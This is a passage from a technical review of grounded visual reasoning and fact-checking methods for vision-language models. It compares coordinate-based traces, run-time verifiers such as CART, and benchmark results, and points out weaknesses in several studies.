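*Thinking with Visual Grounding* includes such a control. Zhang and colleagues collected 19,909 correct reasoning traces from larger models and extracted the objects in each. An agent located these objects using SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in a short phrase. Another model marked where the trace mentioned each object, and software filled in the coordinates so that the language model could not invent them. This produced three versions of each trace, one without coordinates, one with boxes and one with points. The researchers trained Gemma3-4B on each version separately, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

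| Benchmark | Untrained | Text only | Boxes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.3 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.9 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| VSR (spatial) | 56.7 | 51.8 | 68.1 | 64.7 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 49.1 | 20.5 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 25.4 | 14.2 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 22.7 | 4.8 | 37.7 | 37.0 |

The grounded 4B models roughly matched Gemma3-27B on SpatialMQA and beat it by about six points on MultihopSpatial. They also beat the text-only version by wide margins, but that version is a poor baseline. Its responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and it ended up scoring below the untrained model on all six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the coordinate tags gave the other versions a structure that kept training stable. Stable training would be an advantage, but it doesn't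 show that the locations help the model reason.

The comparison with the untrained model has a different weakness. The training data included questions from VSR, SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial, so practice on those kinds of question could account for much of the gain. But scores also rose by 11 to 12 points on EmbSpatial, which was not a source of training data.

### Boxes that bring back part of the image

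Coordinates alone give the model no new view of the image, so some systems use each box to put part of the image back into the context. *VGR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) stores a detailed map of the image's features. When the model writes a box, software takes the features inside it, compresses them and inserts them as visual tokens right after the coordinates.

VGR, built on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, scored 67.7% on the chart-reading test ChartQA, while a baseline with the same image compression scored 58.7%. VGR still scored 66.2% without the re-inserted features, so most of the gain came from the added training data with written reasoning. On the general test MMStar, re-insertion accounted for 2.0 of the 4.5 points gained.

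Wang and colleagues also replaced the correct regions with random ones. They report a substantial loss even when the coordinates in the text stayed correct, which suggests that the model uses the inserted features. The size of the loss is unclear, because the table for this experiment repeats the figures from an unrelated one.

*Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates locating the relevant objects from answering the question. The model first writes coordinates for boxes around the objects relevant to the question. Software then draws the boxes on the image and crops up to three of the boxed regions. The same model answers from the marked image and the crops.

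V* has 191 questions about small details in large photographs. Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 81.7% on it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 89.0% with the two-stage procedure. Training both stages raised the two-stage score to 93.2%. Given the true boxes, the trained model scored 93.7%, which is one more correct answer. Random boxes lowered accuracy, although the trained model lost much less than the original. Li and colleagues also show cases in which the model cropped the right region but misread it. In one, a clock's hour hand pointed to 11, but the model read the clock as 12.

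These experiments show that the content of the crop returned for a box matters. A random crop fills the context with irrelevant detail, so its effect can't show whether the box's coordinates would have helped without a crop.

### Boxes drawn by doctors

Automatically generated boxes are often wrong, which could hide the benefit of good ones. For *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had three doctors annotate about 12,000 brain scan slices, which took around 2,100 hours of expert labour. Each record contains boxes around relevant regions, a description of any abnormality, grades on standard clinical scales, and a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia.

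Models trained to write all of this diagnosed more accurately than models trained to give only the diagnosis. ExGra-Med, a medical VLM, rose from 49.4% to 60.4%, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL from 50.5% to 55.0%. Results were about 4 to 5 points lower with GPT-4.1's traces than with the doctors' traces. GPT-4.1 often misplaced its boxes and also invented abnormalities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the boxes.

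Le-Duc and colleagues did isolate it in ExGra-Med by supplying correct parts of the trace at test time. The true boxes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, while adding the true descriptions raised it to 99%. The descriptions evidently contained almost everything needed for the diagnosis, and the model couldn't reliably produce them even when given the correct boxes.

The form of the box also affected accuracy, which was 62% when the true boxes were written as numbers and 73% when the same boxes were drawn on the scan. Le-Duc and colleagues found that with written boxes, the model often named anatomical structures but made little use of the coordinates. The exact percentages are uncertain because all 1,542 test slices come from just nine patients.

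### The same models without boxes

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *iVGR*, tested whether models trained to write bounding boxes still need them when answering. They used two existing models, DeepEyes, which receives a crop of the image for the box it requests, and TreeVGR, which only writes the coordinates. Both models scored slightly higher on average over eight benchmarks when prompted to reason in words alone, although their training had not prepared them to answer this way. DeepEyes rose from 74.1% to 75.1% and TreeVGR from 74.7% to 75.7%.

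To find out why, Zhang and colleagues labelled the correct regions in HR-Bench 8K, a set of very large photographs, and grouped the questions by the IoU of the models' boxes. For DeepEyes, crops helped when the IoU was above 0.5 and hurt when the box was poor, so bad crops seem to add visual noise. TreeVGR did worse with boxes at every level of IoU, even the highest, so faulty boxes can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues propose that writing coordinates interferes with the main task of answering.

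Learning to write bounding boxes may still help a model even when it doesn't write them at test time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 69.1% over five benchmarks after reinforcement learning on text traces. After the same training on traces with boxes, it averaged 70.8% when it wrote boxes at test time and 71.1% when it didn't. The iVGR method trains on both kinds of trace and rewards text traces that describe the same content as a good trace with boxes. It averaged 72.4% without boxes at test time and 71.5% with them. On this account, practice at locating objects improves ordinary reasoning, and writing out the coordinates afterward is unnecessary and can hinder it.

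### Randomizing coordinates during decoding

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, tested directly whether models use the coordinates they write. The obvious test is to let the model finish its trace, replace the coordinates with random ones, and see whether the answer changes. But suppose the trace contains this:

> The first mug is at [150, 500] and the plate is at [535, 525], so the mug is left of the plate.

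Changing [150, 500] to [900, 500] afterwards leaves the conclusion "left of the plate" unchanged, so the model can answer from those words even if it originally derived them from the coordinates. The test would then wrongly suggest that the coordinates had no effect.

Yan and colleagues instead make the change during decoding, while the model generates its text. As soon as the model writes [150, 500], software replaces it with a random location. The software also resets the key-value cache, which stores the model's calculations for earlier tokens, to remove any record of the original coordinates. The model then continues from the altered text, and the software replaces each later coordinate in the same way. If the model compares coordinates to decide which object is left of another, it should now reach wrong conclusions.

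Yan and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four open models and two they trained themselves.

| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V* | CountQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR-7B-CI (before reinforcement learning) | −0.62 | −0.50 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| TreeVGR-7B-RL (after it) | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| iVGR-8B | −0.93 | −0.41 | −0.99 | −2.64 |
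| DeepEyes-7B | +0.63 | +0.02 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| Own model, "appended" style | −1.64 | −0.61 | −2.36 | −0.23 |
| Own model, "reflection" style | −3.63 | −2.50 | −4.16 | −3.88 |

On the spatial tests and V*, no open model lost as much as one point. On counting, only TreeVGR-7B-RL and iVGR-8B lost more than one point. So for most questions, the coordinates in these traces had little causal effect on the answer, however precise they looked.

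A small change doesn't prove that a model can't use coordinates, because the model may have used the image to override an implausible location. The trace also still contains the object's name, and the word "knife" is enough to locate the knife in a photograph that has only one.

Yan and colleagues trained two models and found that the style of the reasoning trace affects how much a model relies on coordinates. In the appended style, a location follows the object's name. In the reflection style, the trace returns to the location with a phrase such as "Looking at [81, 480]" before describing what is there. The reflection style made the model more dependent on the coordinates in all four tests, but it improved accuracy on only one of the benchmarks tested, counting.

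### A matched comparison with text reasoning

Yan and colleagues next compared grounded and text-only training under similar conditions. They reused questions and object annotations from *Thinking with Visual Grounding* but replaced its traces, which they considered far too long. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a short text explanation for each question, then edited it to include the correct points. Filtering left 6,368 examples. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on either the text or the grounded traces, then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate locations only in the grounded version. They trained each version three times and tested each trained model three times.

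The table shows the grounded score minus the text-only score in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialMQA | −1.0 ± 2.1 | −0.9 ± 1.8 |
| MultihopSpatial | −1.3 ± 1.3 | −2.7 ± 1.9 |
| EmbSpatial | +0.2 ± 0.7 | −1.7 ± 0.9 |
| VSR | −0.2 ± 1.5 | −5.5 ± 1.3 |
| OmniSpatial | −0.3 ± 1.2 | +0.9 ± 1.5 |
| ERQA | +0.3 ± 2.7 | −0.9 ± 3.0 |
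| V* | +1.0 ± 2.7 | +2.3 ± 2.7 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | −0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.6 ± 1.0 |
| TreeBench | +1.8 ± 3.1 | −0.1 ± 2.7 |
| CountQA | +3.6 ± 2.4 | +3.4 ± 3.3 |
| FSC-147 (counting) | +2.6 ± 1.3 | +2.1 ± 1.4 |

Counting improved by about 2 to 4 points at both stages. None of the six spatial tests or three perception tests showed a clear gain, and three spatial scores were clearly lower after reinforcement learning. The intervals for V* and TreeBench are wide enough to allow a gain of several points, so those results are weaker evidence against grounding than the ones for EmbSpatial and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

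The reflection-style model lost 4.2 points on V* when its coordinates were random, but even with its own coordinates it had no clear advantage over text-only reasoning. A model can therefore depend on a fact in its trace without benefiting from having written it. Causal faithfulness is separate from accuracy here, as visual faithfulness was in the repair experiments of Uppaal and colleagues.

Another experiment supports this. Yan and colleagues replaced a growing share of the coordinates in the training data with random ones. When all of them were random, the model had almost stopped using coordinates, and randomizing them during decoding lowered its MultihopSpatial score by only 0.15 points instead of 3.63. Its accuracy on the spatial and perception tests hardly changed, but its accuracy on CountQA fell steadily as the share of random coordinates grew.

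### References that words cannot describe

Yan and colleagues explain the exception for counting with undescribable references, which are things in the image that words can't easily single out. In the mug photograph, "the red mug right of the plate" identifies one object, so coordinates add little. If 40 identical mugs lay scattered across the table, it would be hard to describe in words which 17 a model had counted, but a list of 17 points would identify them.

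They tested this idea with three artificial tasks:

- **Wire-tracing.** Eight wires cross the picture, and the model must say where a given wire ends.
- **Counting shapes.** The model counts the copies of an outlined polygon among 29 to 41 grey shapes.
- **Following arrows.** Each of 48 blobs has an arrow to another blob, and the model must follow the arrows for two, four or six steps.

For each task, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer directly, to reason in words, or to reason with coordinates. In the arrow task, positions in a text trace had to be described in words, such as "the sixth from the left" in some part of the image, while a grounded trace used a point such as [311, 632].

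On wire-tracing, grounded reasoning scored 69.3% and text reasoning 24.4%. On counting, grounded reasoning scored 95.2% and direct answering 34.4%. The count had only four possible values, so guessing would have scored about 25%.

Yan and colleagues then put text labels on the objects or positions that mattered, so the model could write "blob 37" in its reasoning instead of describing a place. With these labels, text reasoning beat grounded reasoning on all three tasks. This is good evidence that much of the value of coordinates comes from naming things that otherwise have no name. But the evidence comes from one training run per version and tasks designed to make the difference large, so the sizes of the gaps don't apply to photographs.

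### BrickVision

Most existing benchmarks test models on things that can be identified in words, so Yan and colleagues built BrickVision, a set of 1,000 questions about piles of toy bricks. The piles lie in irregular positions and often differ only in how one or two bricks are placed. The model must point to two identical piles ("duplicate"), point to the only pile without a copy ("unpaired"), find a piece shown in an enlarged view ("crop"), or count bricks in a particular arrangement. Scores are percentages.

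| Model | Crop | Counting | Duplicate | Unpaired | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 25.2 | 74.8 | 84.8 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.2 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.4 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.4 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to answer directly | 8.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
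| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on text reasoning | 85.2 | 66.4 | 39.1 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on grounded reasoning | 91.6 | 95.3 | 64.7 | 79.9 | 82.9 |

GPT-6 Astra scores far higher than the other general-purpose models, and Yan and colleagues don't know why. It is weak at counting, where it scores 25.2%. The three trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B were trained on computer-generated scenes like those in the test, so their scores can be used to compare reasoning styles but not to rank them against the other models.

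Grounded reasoning beats text reasoning by 21.7 points here. But text reasoning still reaches 61.2%, which is too high for a benchmark that supposedly requires references that are impossible to describe, so "hard to describe" would be more accurate. With enough training, a model can apparently find workable descriptions for many of the piles, or keep track of them without writing anything precise.

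### Why the studies disagree

The study by Yan and colleagues and *Thinking with Visual Grounding* share five benchmarks and some training questions. Their biggest difference is the strength of the text-only baseline. In the earlier study, grounded reasoning beat the text-only model by 13 to 40 points on spatial tests, but the text-only model had deteriorated in training. In the later study, the text-only model trained normally, and grounded reasoning was better at counting but not on spatial tests. The earlier study also used Gemma3-4B, while the later one used Qwen3-VL-8B. A smaller model with a coarser view of the image may benefit more from coordinates, but testing that would require a sound text-only baseline for Gemma.

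Poor training data is a weaker explanation for the lack of gains. Yan and colleagues found oversized and misplaced boxes in TreeVGR's training data, including several that enclosed a book's entire cover. Such errors could explain why TreeVGR's answers depend little on its coordinates. But training on their own cleaner data increased reliance on coordinates without improving spatial or perception scores, so poor data can't be the only reason.

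The two studies differ on whether boxes or points work better. Zhang and colleagues found points better for counting with Gemma. Yan and colleagues found that boxes scored 2.3 points higher on CountQA, while points did slightly better on two spatial tests.

Returning pixels to the model can help, even though bare coordinates add little on most tasks. In *Perceive-to-Reason*, a box leads to a closer view of a small object, which can give the model detail it didn't have before. iVGR's models reason best without written boxes, but they improved further on V* when they received crops, from 86.4% to 90.1% for the 7B version. In *S-Chain*, drawing the boxes on the scan helped far more than writing them down.

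Explanations differ for why models can do better without boxes. Yan and colleagues argue that their randomization results count against *iVGR*, because if faulty boxes misled the models, entirely random ones should do serious damage. But *iVGR* attributes the problem to faulty boxes only for DeepEyes and its crops. For TreeVGR, it points to the extra work of writing coordinates. The randomization results fit that explanation well, since a model that doesn't use its coordinates gains nothing from them but still has to produce them. Counting would be the exception, because there keeping track of objects helps more than the extra work hurts. However, neither study tests interference directly, and the differences that *iVGR* reports average only one point.

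Results on the benefits of grounded training also conflict somewhat. *iVGR* found that training with boxes improved later reasoning in words by 2 points over text-only training. Yan and colleagues found no clear benefit from grounded training outside counting, but they tested the grounded models only with coordinates. Testing those models without coordinates could help settle the question.

This suggests that a fact schema should require a location only where it has a purpose. Locations make every entry easier to check, whether or not the model uses them, and tests that edit the words of a trace can show whether the other fields affect the answer. Coordinates help the model's own reasoning most when objects can't be told apart by description. Yan and colleagues point out that good training data for such cases is hard to get, because automatic labelling tools find objects from their descriptions.

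## Checking each stated fact against the image during reasoning

A model asked for explicit facts, with or without coordinates, can still write false ones. Several groups have therefore added software that checks the model's statements against the image before the final answer. The most detailed example is CART (Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces), which Cheng and colleagues presented in July 2026. It checks facts while the model is still writing its reasoning trace and sends the model back when one fails.

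### How CART checks an assertion

CART trains a VLM to write short assertions between its sentences. An assertion applies a predicate to one or more named things and compares the result with a value:

predicate(argument₁, …, argumentₖ) ⋈ value, where ⋈ is =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥.

For the mug photograph, one assertion could be count(red_mugs) = 3. The 14 predicates cover existence, number, colour, shape, size, material, actions, shared attributes and six spatial relations. Each has a short list of possible values, such as 12 colours or the numbers from 0 to 20. After a sentence, the model can write one assertion, several, or a marker meaning that no assertion applies.

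Each assertion goes through up to four stages:

1. Grounding DINO, a separate detector that finds objects from their names, looks for each thing the assertion mentions. CART keeps the best box if the detector's confidence is at least 0.3. Otherwise it uses the whole image, which happens for 6.2% of names.
2. A small network receives the image features from inside the boxes, together with the language model's internal representation of the assertion. It outputs a visual score between 0 and 1, and the assertion fails if the score is below 0.85.
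3. A program adds the assertion to those already accepted and looks for a contradiction, such as two different values for the same count.
4. If the assertion fails either check, CART deletes it and the sentence before it, returns to the last accepted assertion and adds a retry marker. The model then continues from there. If CART hasn't accepted anything yet, the model starts again.

CART allows three retries per question. If they run out, it takes the answer from what remains of the trace or has the model answer without checks. This happened on 2.1% of questions from GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs.

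The network in the second stage is not fully independent of the language model it checks, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. For a relation, CART averages the features from both boxes, so left_of(mug, plate) and left_of(plate, mug) produce the same visual input, and only the language model's representation distinguishes them. For a count, the network receives features from the single best box for "red mugs", which may contain only one mug. Image features carry some information about their surroundings, but for relations and counts the check probably relies heavily on the language model.

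### Running the algorithm on the mugs

Suppose the model has to say how many red mugs are to the left of the plate, and its first attempt puts all three there. With invented scores, the process might look like this:

| Sentence | Assertion | Visual score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plate is blue. | color(plate) = blue | 0.97 | Accepted |
| There are three red mugs. | count(red_mugs) = 3 | 0.92 | Accepted |
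| All three are left of the plate. | count(red_mugs_left_of_plate) = 3 | 0.38 | Rejected |
| Two of them are left of the plate. | count(red_mugs_left_of_plate) = 2 | 0.90 | Accepted |

After the rejection, CART deletes the third sentence and its assertion and returns to count(red_mugs) = 3. The second attempt passes, and the model answers "two". If the model later wrote count(red_mugs) = 4, the logical check would reject the assertion even if its visual score were high.

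The same rule can preserve a mistake. Suppose the model misses one of the three red mugs at the second sentence, writes count(red_mugs) = 2, and the checker accepts it. If the model later writes count(red_mugs) = 3, the logical check rejects this correct assertion because it contradicts the earlier one. CART then returns to the last accepted assertion, which leaves the false count in place. The algorithm has no step for withdrawing an accepted assertion.

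### The snowball rate

Cheng and colleagues measure how often an error spoils the rest of a trace. Let eₜ be 1 if step t is wrong and 0 if it is right, in a trace of T steps. If the first error is at step t, the snowball rate is

S = P(eₜ₊₁ = … = e_T = 1 | eₜ = 1, e₁ = … = eₜ₋₁ = 0).

The rate is the share of faulty traces in which every step after the first error is also wrong. If 100 traces contain an error and 65 of them have no correct step after it, the rate is 0.65. Three annotators labelled the steps of each trace, and partly correct steps counted as wrong.

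The snowball rate does not measure how often a first error occurs, so a model could make more errors and still have a lower rate. It also excludes any trace with even one correct step after the error, even if the final answer is wrong. It is best read alongside accuracy.

### Contributions of the parts

The table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT-13B. Accuracy is on GQA, and the other columns come from a sample of GQA questions.

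| Version | Accuracy (%) | Snowball rate | Assertions rejected (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.4 | 0.14 | 14.2 | 2.41 |
| No return after a failed check | 65.2 | 0.52 | 14.5 | 1.95 |
| No logical check | 67.1 | 0.23 | 11.4 | 2.38 |
| No visual check | 66.4 | 0.31 | 8.2 | 2.05 |
| Model's own attention instead of the detector | 66.9 | 0.25 | 21.3 | 2.35 |
| Assertion forced after every step | 66.8 | 0.18 | 25.4 | 3.84 |
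| Assertions without checks | 65.5 | 0.60 | – | 1.90 |
| No assertions | 64.8 | 0.65 | – | 1.82 |

Writing assertions without checking them lowered the snowball rate only from 0.65 to 0.60 and raised accuracy by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from letting the model retry after a failed check. One retry lowered the snowball rate to 0.29 and a second lowered it to 0.17, but raising the limit from three to ten made almost no difference.

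The logical check is surprisingly effective on its own, even though it doesn't use the image. Without the visual check, the system still reached a snowball rate of 0.31. Many errors apparently lead the model to produce statements that contradict its earlier ones.

Forcing an assertion after every step made traces 46% longer and raised the share of rejected assertions from 14.2% to 25.4%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to empty or invented assertions after sentences that didn't need one. A fact schema therefore seems to work better if the model can leave it blank.

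The ablations don't cleanly separate the effect of training on assertions from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives identical scores on three benchmarks for ordinary fine-tuning, CART without assertions, and a model that supposedly trained on assertions but ran without checks. Another row for unchecked assertions has slightly different scores. Depending on which row is used as the baseline, the run-time checks add 3.9 or 4.6 points on GQA. Fine-tuning accounts for more of the improvement, since the original model scored 56.7% with step-by-step reasoning and about two thirds of the 218,000 training examples came from GQA.

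Other figures also conflict. The snowball rate without returns is 0.52 in the table, but the appendix gives 0.61 for the trained model with its checks switched off. These should be about the same, because a check that never sends the model back shouldn't change what it writes. The share of rejected assertions is 14.2% in the table but 28% in the appendix. The table's figure fits better with the reported average of 0.4 returns per trace, because GQA training traces contain 3.1 assertions on average and 14.2% of 3.1 is 0.44.

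The paper reports at most 18% extra running time, and 12% for this model on single questions. However, the table implies a 32% increase over the fine-tuned model that writes no assertions.

CART also raised Qwen2-VL-7B's GQA score to 62.1%, from 56.5% for the version without run-time checks. Both models are much weaker than the best current ones. Newer models probably make fewer of the simple errors that CART catches, so the gains may not carry over to them.

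### The error-reduction theorem

Cheng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the snowball rate. It depends on five quantities:

- S₀ is the snowball rate without checks.
- γ, the coverage, is the probability that an error makes a later assertion false.
- δ is the probability that the checker accepts a false assertion, including mistakes by the detector.
- K is the number of assertions after the first error.
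- ε is the probability that the error still snowballs after the checker has caught it.

An assertion exposes the error if it is false and the checker rejects it, which has a probability of at least γ(1 − δ). The probability that one assertion misses the error is therefore at most q = 1 − γ(1 − δ). If the checks are independent, the probability that all K miss it is at most qᴷ. Combining the missed and caught cases gives

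S ≤ S₀ × qᴷ + ε × (1 − qᴷ).

For GQA, the paper uses γ = 0.72, δ = 0.07, ε = 0.12, S₀ = 0.68 and K = 3. Then q = 1 − 0.72 × 0.93 = 0.33, and q³ = 0.036. The limit is 0.68 × 0.036 + 0.12 × 0.964 = 0.14, the same as the measured rate. As the paper notes, this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the parameters and the measured rate come from the same sample of questions.

Adding more assertions can't bring the limit below ε, which is 0.12 here. Of 23 failed recoveries on GQA, 15 happened because the model repeated essentially the same error. Once a few assertions are in place, improving recovery would therefore help more than adding assertions.

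The worked example is probably too favourable. It assumes three assertions after the error, but GQA training traces average only 3.1 in total, and with one assertion after the error the limit rises to 0.31. The checks are also not fully independent, and the paper's allowance for this raises the example's limit to 0.275. However, the theorem leaves out the assertion attached to the faulty step itself, which may often catch the error.

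The value of δ is a bigger problem. In the theorem, δ is the share of false assertions that the checker accepts, but the appendix defines its estimate of 0.07 as the share of accepted assertions that are false. The paper reports that the checker rejects 14.2% of all assertions and 5% of true ones. If 7% of the accepted assertions are false, then the checker accepts about 38% of false assertions. Using that value for δ raises the limit from 0.14 to 0.21. The theorem and the measured rate still hold, but the checker may miss many more errors than 0.07 suggests.

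### Checking a finished trace

*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) adds visual evidence after the model has written a complete reasoning trace, without changing the trace. A small classifier selects the steps that need visual evidence, Grounding DINO finds a relevant image region for each, and a VLM describes that region. The original model then answers from the question, the trace and these descriptions.

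If the mug trace includes a sentence about a spoon on the plate, CoRGI might add a description of an empty plate. It doesn't delete the original sentence, so the model has to detect the conflict. CoRGI also can't stop an early error from affecting later steps, which Yi and Shang list as a limitation.

CoRGI's main reported gains are measured against answers given without step-by-step reasoning. On VCR, a test of common-sense questions about film scenes, the share of questions for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose both the right answer and the right reason rose by 8.4 points with CoRGI and by 6.6 with step-by-step reasoning alone. CoRGI's gains over step-by-step reasoning ranged from 0.1 points on ScienceQA to 4.0 on the hallucination test HallusionBench. Describing the whole image instead of selected regions lowered the score for VCR answers by 1.3 points and the ScienceQA score by only 0.1, so locating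 the evidence precisely mattered little on the science questions.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, present a scoring method, FaithEvi, and a system that uses it, FaithAct. FaithEvi extracts the objects that each step mentions. A classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates the probability that each object is present, and Grounding DINO tries to locate it. The combined confidence is

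c = 0.7 × presence estimate + 0.3 × detector confidence.

An object scores 0 if c is below 0.4, 1 if c is above 0.6, and c itself in between. A step's score is the average over its objects, and a trace's score is the average over its steps. "A blue plate with a silver spoon" would score 0.5 if FaithEvi found the plate and rejected the spoon. But "three red mugs left of the plate" would score 1, because it checks only that mugs and a plate exist.

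In FaithAct's published algorithm, the model first drafts the whole trace. FaithAct then checks every object in the draft and gives the model the results, including boxes and counts, to use in rewriting it. FaithAct therefore resembles CoRGI more than CART, although unlike CoRGI it replaces the original trace. The paper, however, describes FaithAct as checking each step before adding it to the trace.

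FaithAct raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average FaithEvi score from 48.2% to 58.9%. But FaithEvi supplies both the feedback and the final score, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Dropping a doubtful object from the reasoning also raises the score, even if the object is in the image. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for Qwen but changed by less than half a percentage point for the other two models. Qwen's average time per question rose from 4.65 to 14.04 seconds.

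One ablation also suggests that FaithAct may be fitted to the metric used to evaluate it. Replacing Grounding DINO with the newer SAM 3 lowered FaithAct's results by about 5% on RealWorldQA. Li and colleagues conclude that FaithAct needs a detector specialised in locating objects. But if FaithEvi still used Grounding DINO to compute the final scores, as the paper's other ablations imply, FaithAct would have an advantage when it used the same detector.

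### Gathering evidence before answering

*EVA* describes a system that checks an answer against evidence from external tools. The model first decides whether it needs tools to answer a question. If so, it calls ones that read text, locate objects or interpret charts, and can change its plan if the results are inadequate. It then drafts an answer, checks whether the evidence supports it, and revises it if necessary.

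EVA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on HallusionBench from 46.4% to 54.4%. It called tools on about 20% of questions, and average time rose from 4.35 to 9.84 seconds. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, improved from 62.3% to 64.4% on the same test and by 0.8 to 2.6 points on three other tests. External evidence can therefore help recent models too, but they have less to gain.

It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from checking. A simpler system that used the same tools once, without replanning or verification, scored 52.1%, achieving most of the gain. Another system revised its own answer using exactly the evidence EVA had collected and scored 53.1%. By that comparison, EVA's way of using the evidence adds 1.3 points. In a separate ablation, removing replanning and verification lowered EVA's score by 5.8 points. The two results may differ because the ablated version still chose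 when to use tools, while the simpler system used them on nearly every question.

Of 50 errors reviewed manually, 23 occurred because the model chose the wrong tool or settings, and 11 because the tool returned wrong or insufficient evidence. In the other 16, the evidence was good but the model misread it or didn't use it properly. Checking the answer against the evidence can correct only this last kind of error.

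The four systems compare as follows. The gains have different baselines, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | What it checks | When | Change in accuracy | Extra time or work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | Each assertion, against the image and earlier assertions | After each step | +3.9 to +4.6 points on GQA over versions without checks | 12% to 32% more time |
| CoRGI | Selected steps, by describing image regions | After the full trace | +0.1 to +4.0 points over step-by-step reasoning | More model calls for evidence and the final answer |
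| FaithAct | Whether the objects in the trace exist | After a full draft | −0.3 to +4.4 points on RealWorldQA over step-by-step reasoning | About 3 times as long |
| EVA | Whether tool evidence supports the answer | Before the final answer | +8.0 points on HallusionBench over direct answers | About 2.3 times as long |

The figures for CART are for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, those for CoRGI and EVA are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and FaithAct's accuracy range covers three models.

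### Wrong rejections

A stricter checker catches more errors but also rejects more true assertions. When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold for the visual score from 0.85 to 0.95, CART rejected about 11% of true assertions instead of 5%. It sent the model back unnecessarily on 8.2% of correct traces, and GQA accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.8%.

Longer traces are also more likely to contain a wrong rejection. If a checker rejects 5% of true assertions independently, a correct trace with three assertions has a 14% chance of at least one wrong rejection, and one with 20 assertions has a 64% chance. On GQA, the model still reached a correct answer in 93% of cases with a wrong rejection. But in a longer trace, wrong rejections could use up all three retries.

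*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning traces, found that checking models missed omissions more often than any other kind of error. A general prompt detected 31% of omissions and a prompt that listed types of error detected 79%, each with false alarms on 20% of clean traces. A prompt focused on omissions detected 90%, but with false alarms on 50% of clean traces.

A weak checker can make the process much less effective. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes a system that answers science questions from retrieved documents. A verifier checks each cited claim and requests another search when the evidence doesn't support it. An 8-billion-parameter verifier made the right decision only 9.9% of the time and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A 32-billion-parameter verifier was right 52.5% of the time and raised accuracy by 16.7 points.

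That is a large gain from a verifier barely more accurate than chance. Rao and colleagues attribute it to more reliable rejections, but the verifier also gives its own answer, so some of the gain may come from having a larger model answer the question. In the most common remaining failure, the verifier rejected a correct answer without giving an alternative.

### Facts the checker cannot express

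CART can check a colour or a spatial relation, but it has no predicate for whether a remark is a joke or a person looks worried. Its GQA accuracy was 66.9% with seven predicates, 69.4% with 14 and 69.8% with 18. The small gain from the last four suggests that 14 are nearly enough for GQA, whose questions are about objects, attributes and relations. On VCR, coverage fell from 0.72 to 0.58, and the snowball rate with checks was 0.22.

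Some claims are hard to check in any notation. In the video and navigation traces that Rahman and colleagues studied, their software could neither confirm nor reject 14.2% of steps. Of these, 42% involved abstract claims, 31% hidden objects, 18% unclear references and 9% complex relations. More predicates could help with some of the relations, but they can't reveal hidden objects.

The check can also fail when an object is absent. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) reports that detectors that locate a described object tend to treat it as present, so they have difficulty rejecting descriptions of things that aren't there. Given the description "silver spoon" and an image without one, such a detector may return the shiny rim of a plate. CART could then accept a false assertion that there is a spoon or reject a true assertion that there isn't.

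The model's output also determines which claims are checked. In CART, a sentence passes automatically if it has no assertion or a malformed one. A model could therefore write true assertions about the plate and make an unchecked claim about the mugs. None of the four systems reliably detects when the model omits a fact, such as the presence of a mug.

### Errors common to model and checker

A separate checker is useful mainly because it might detect what the model missed. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

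The models were also more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. After adjusting for how readily each checker accepted errors and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the checker had produced it. For a checker that accepts 60% of another model's errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean accepting 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean accepting 93%.

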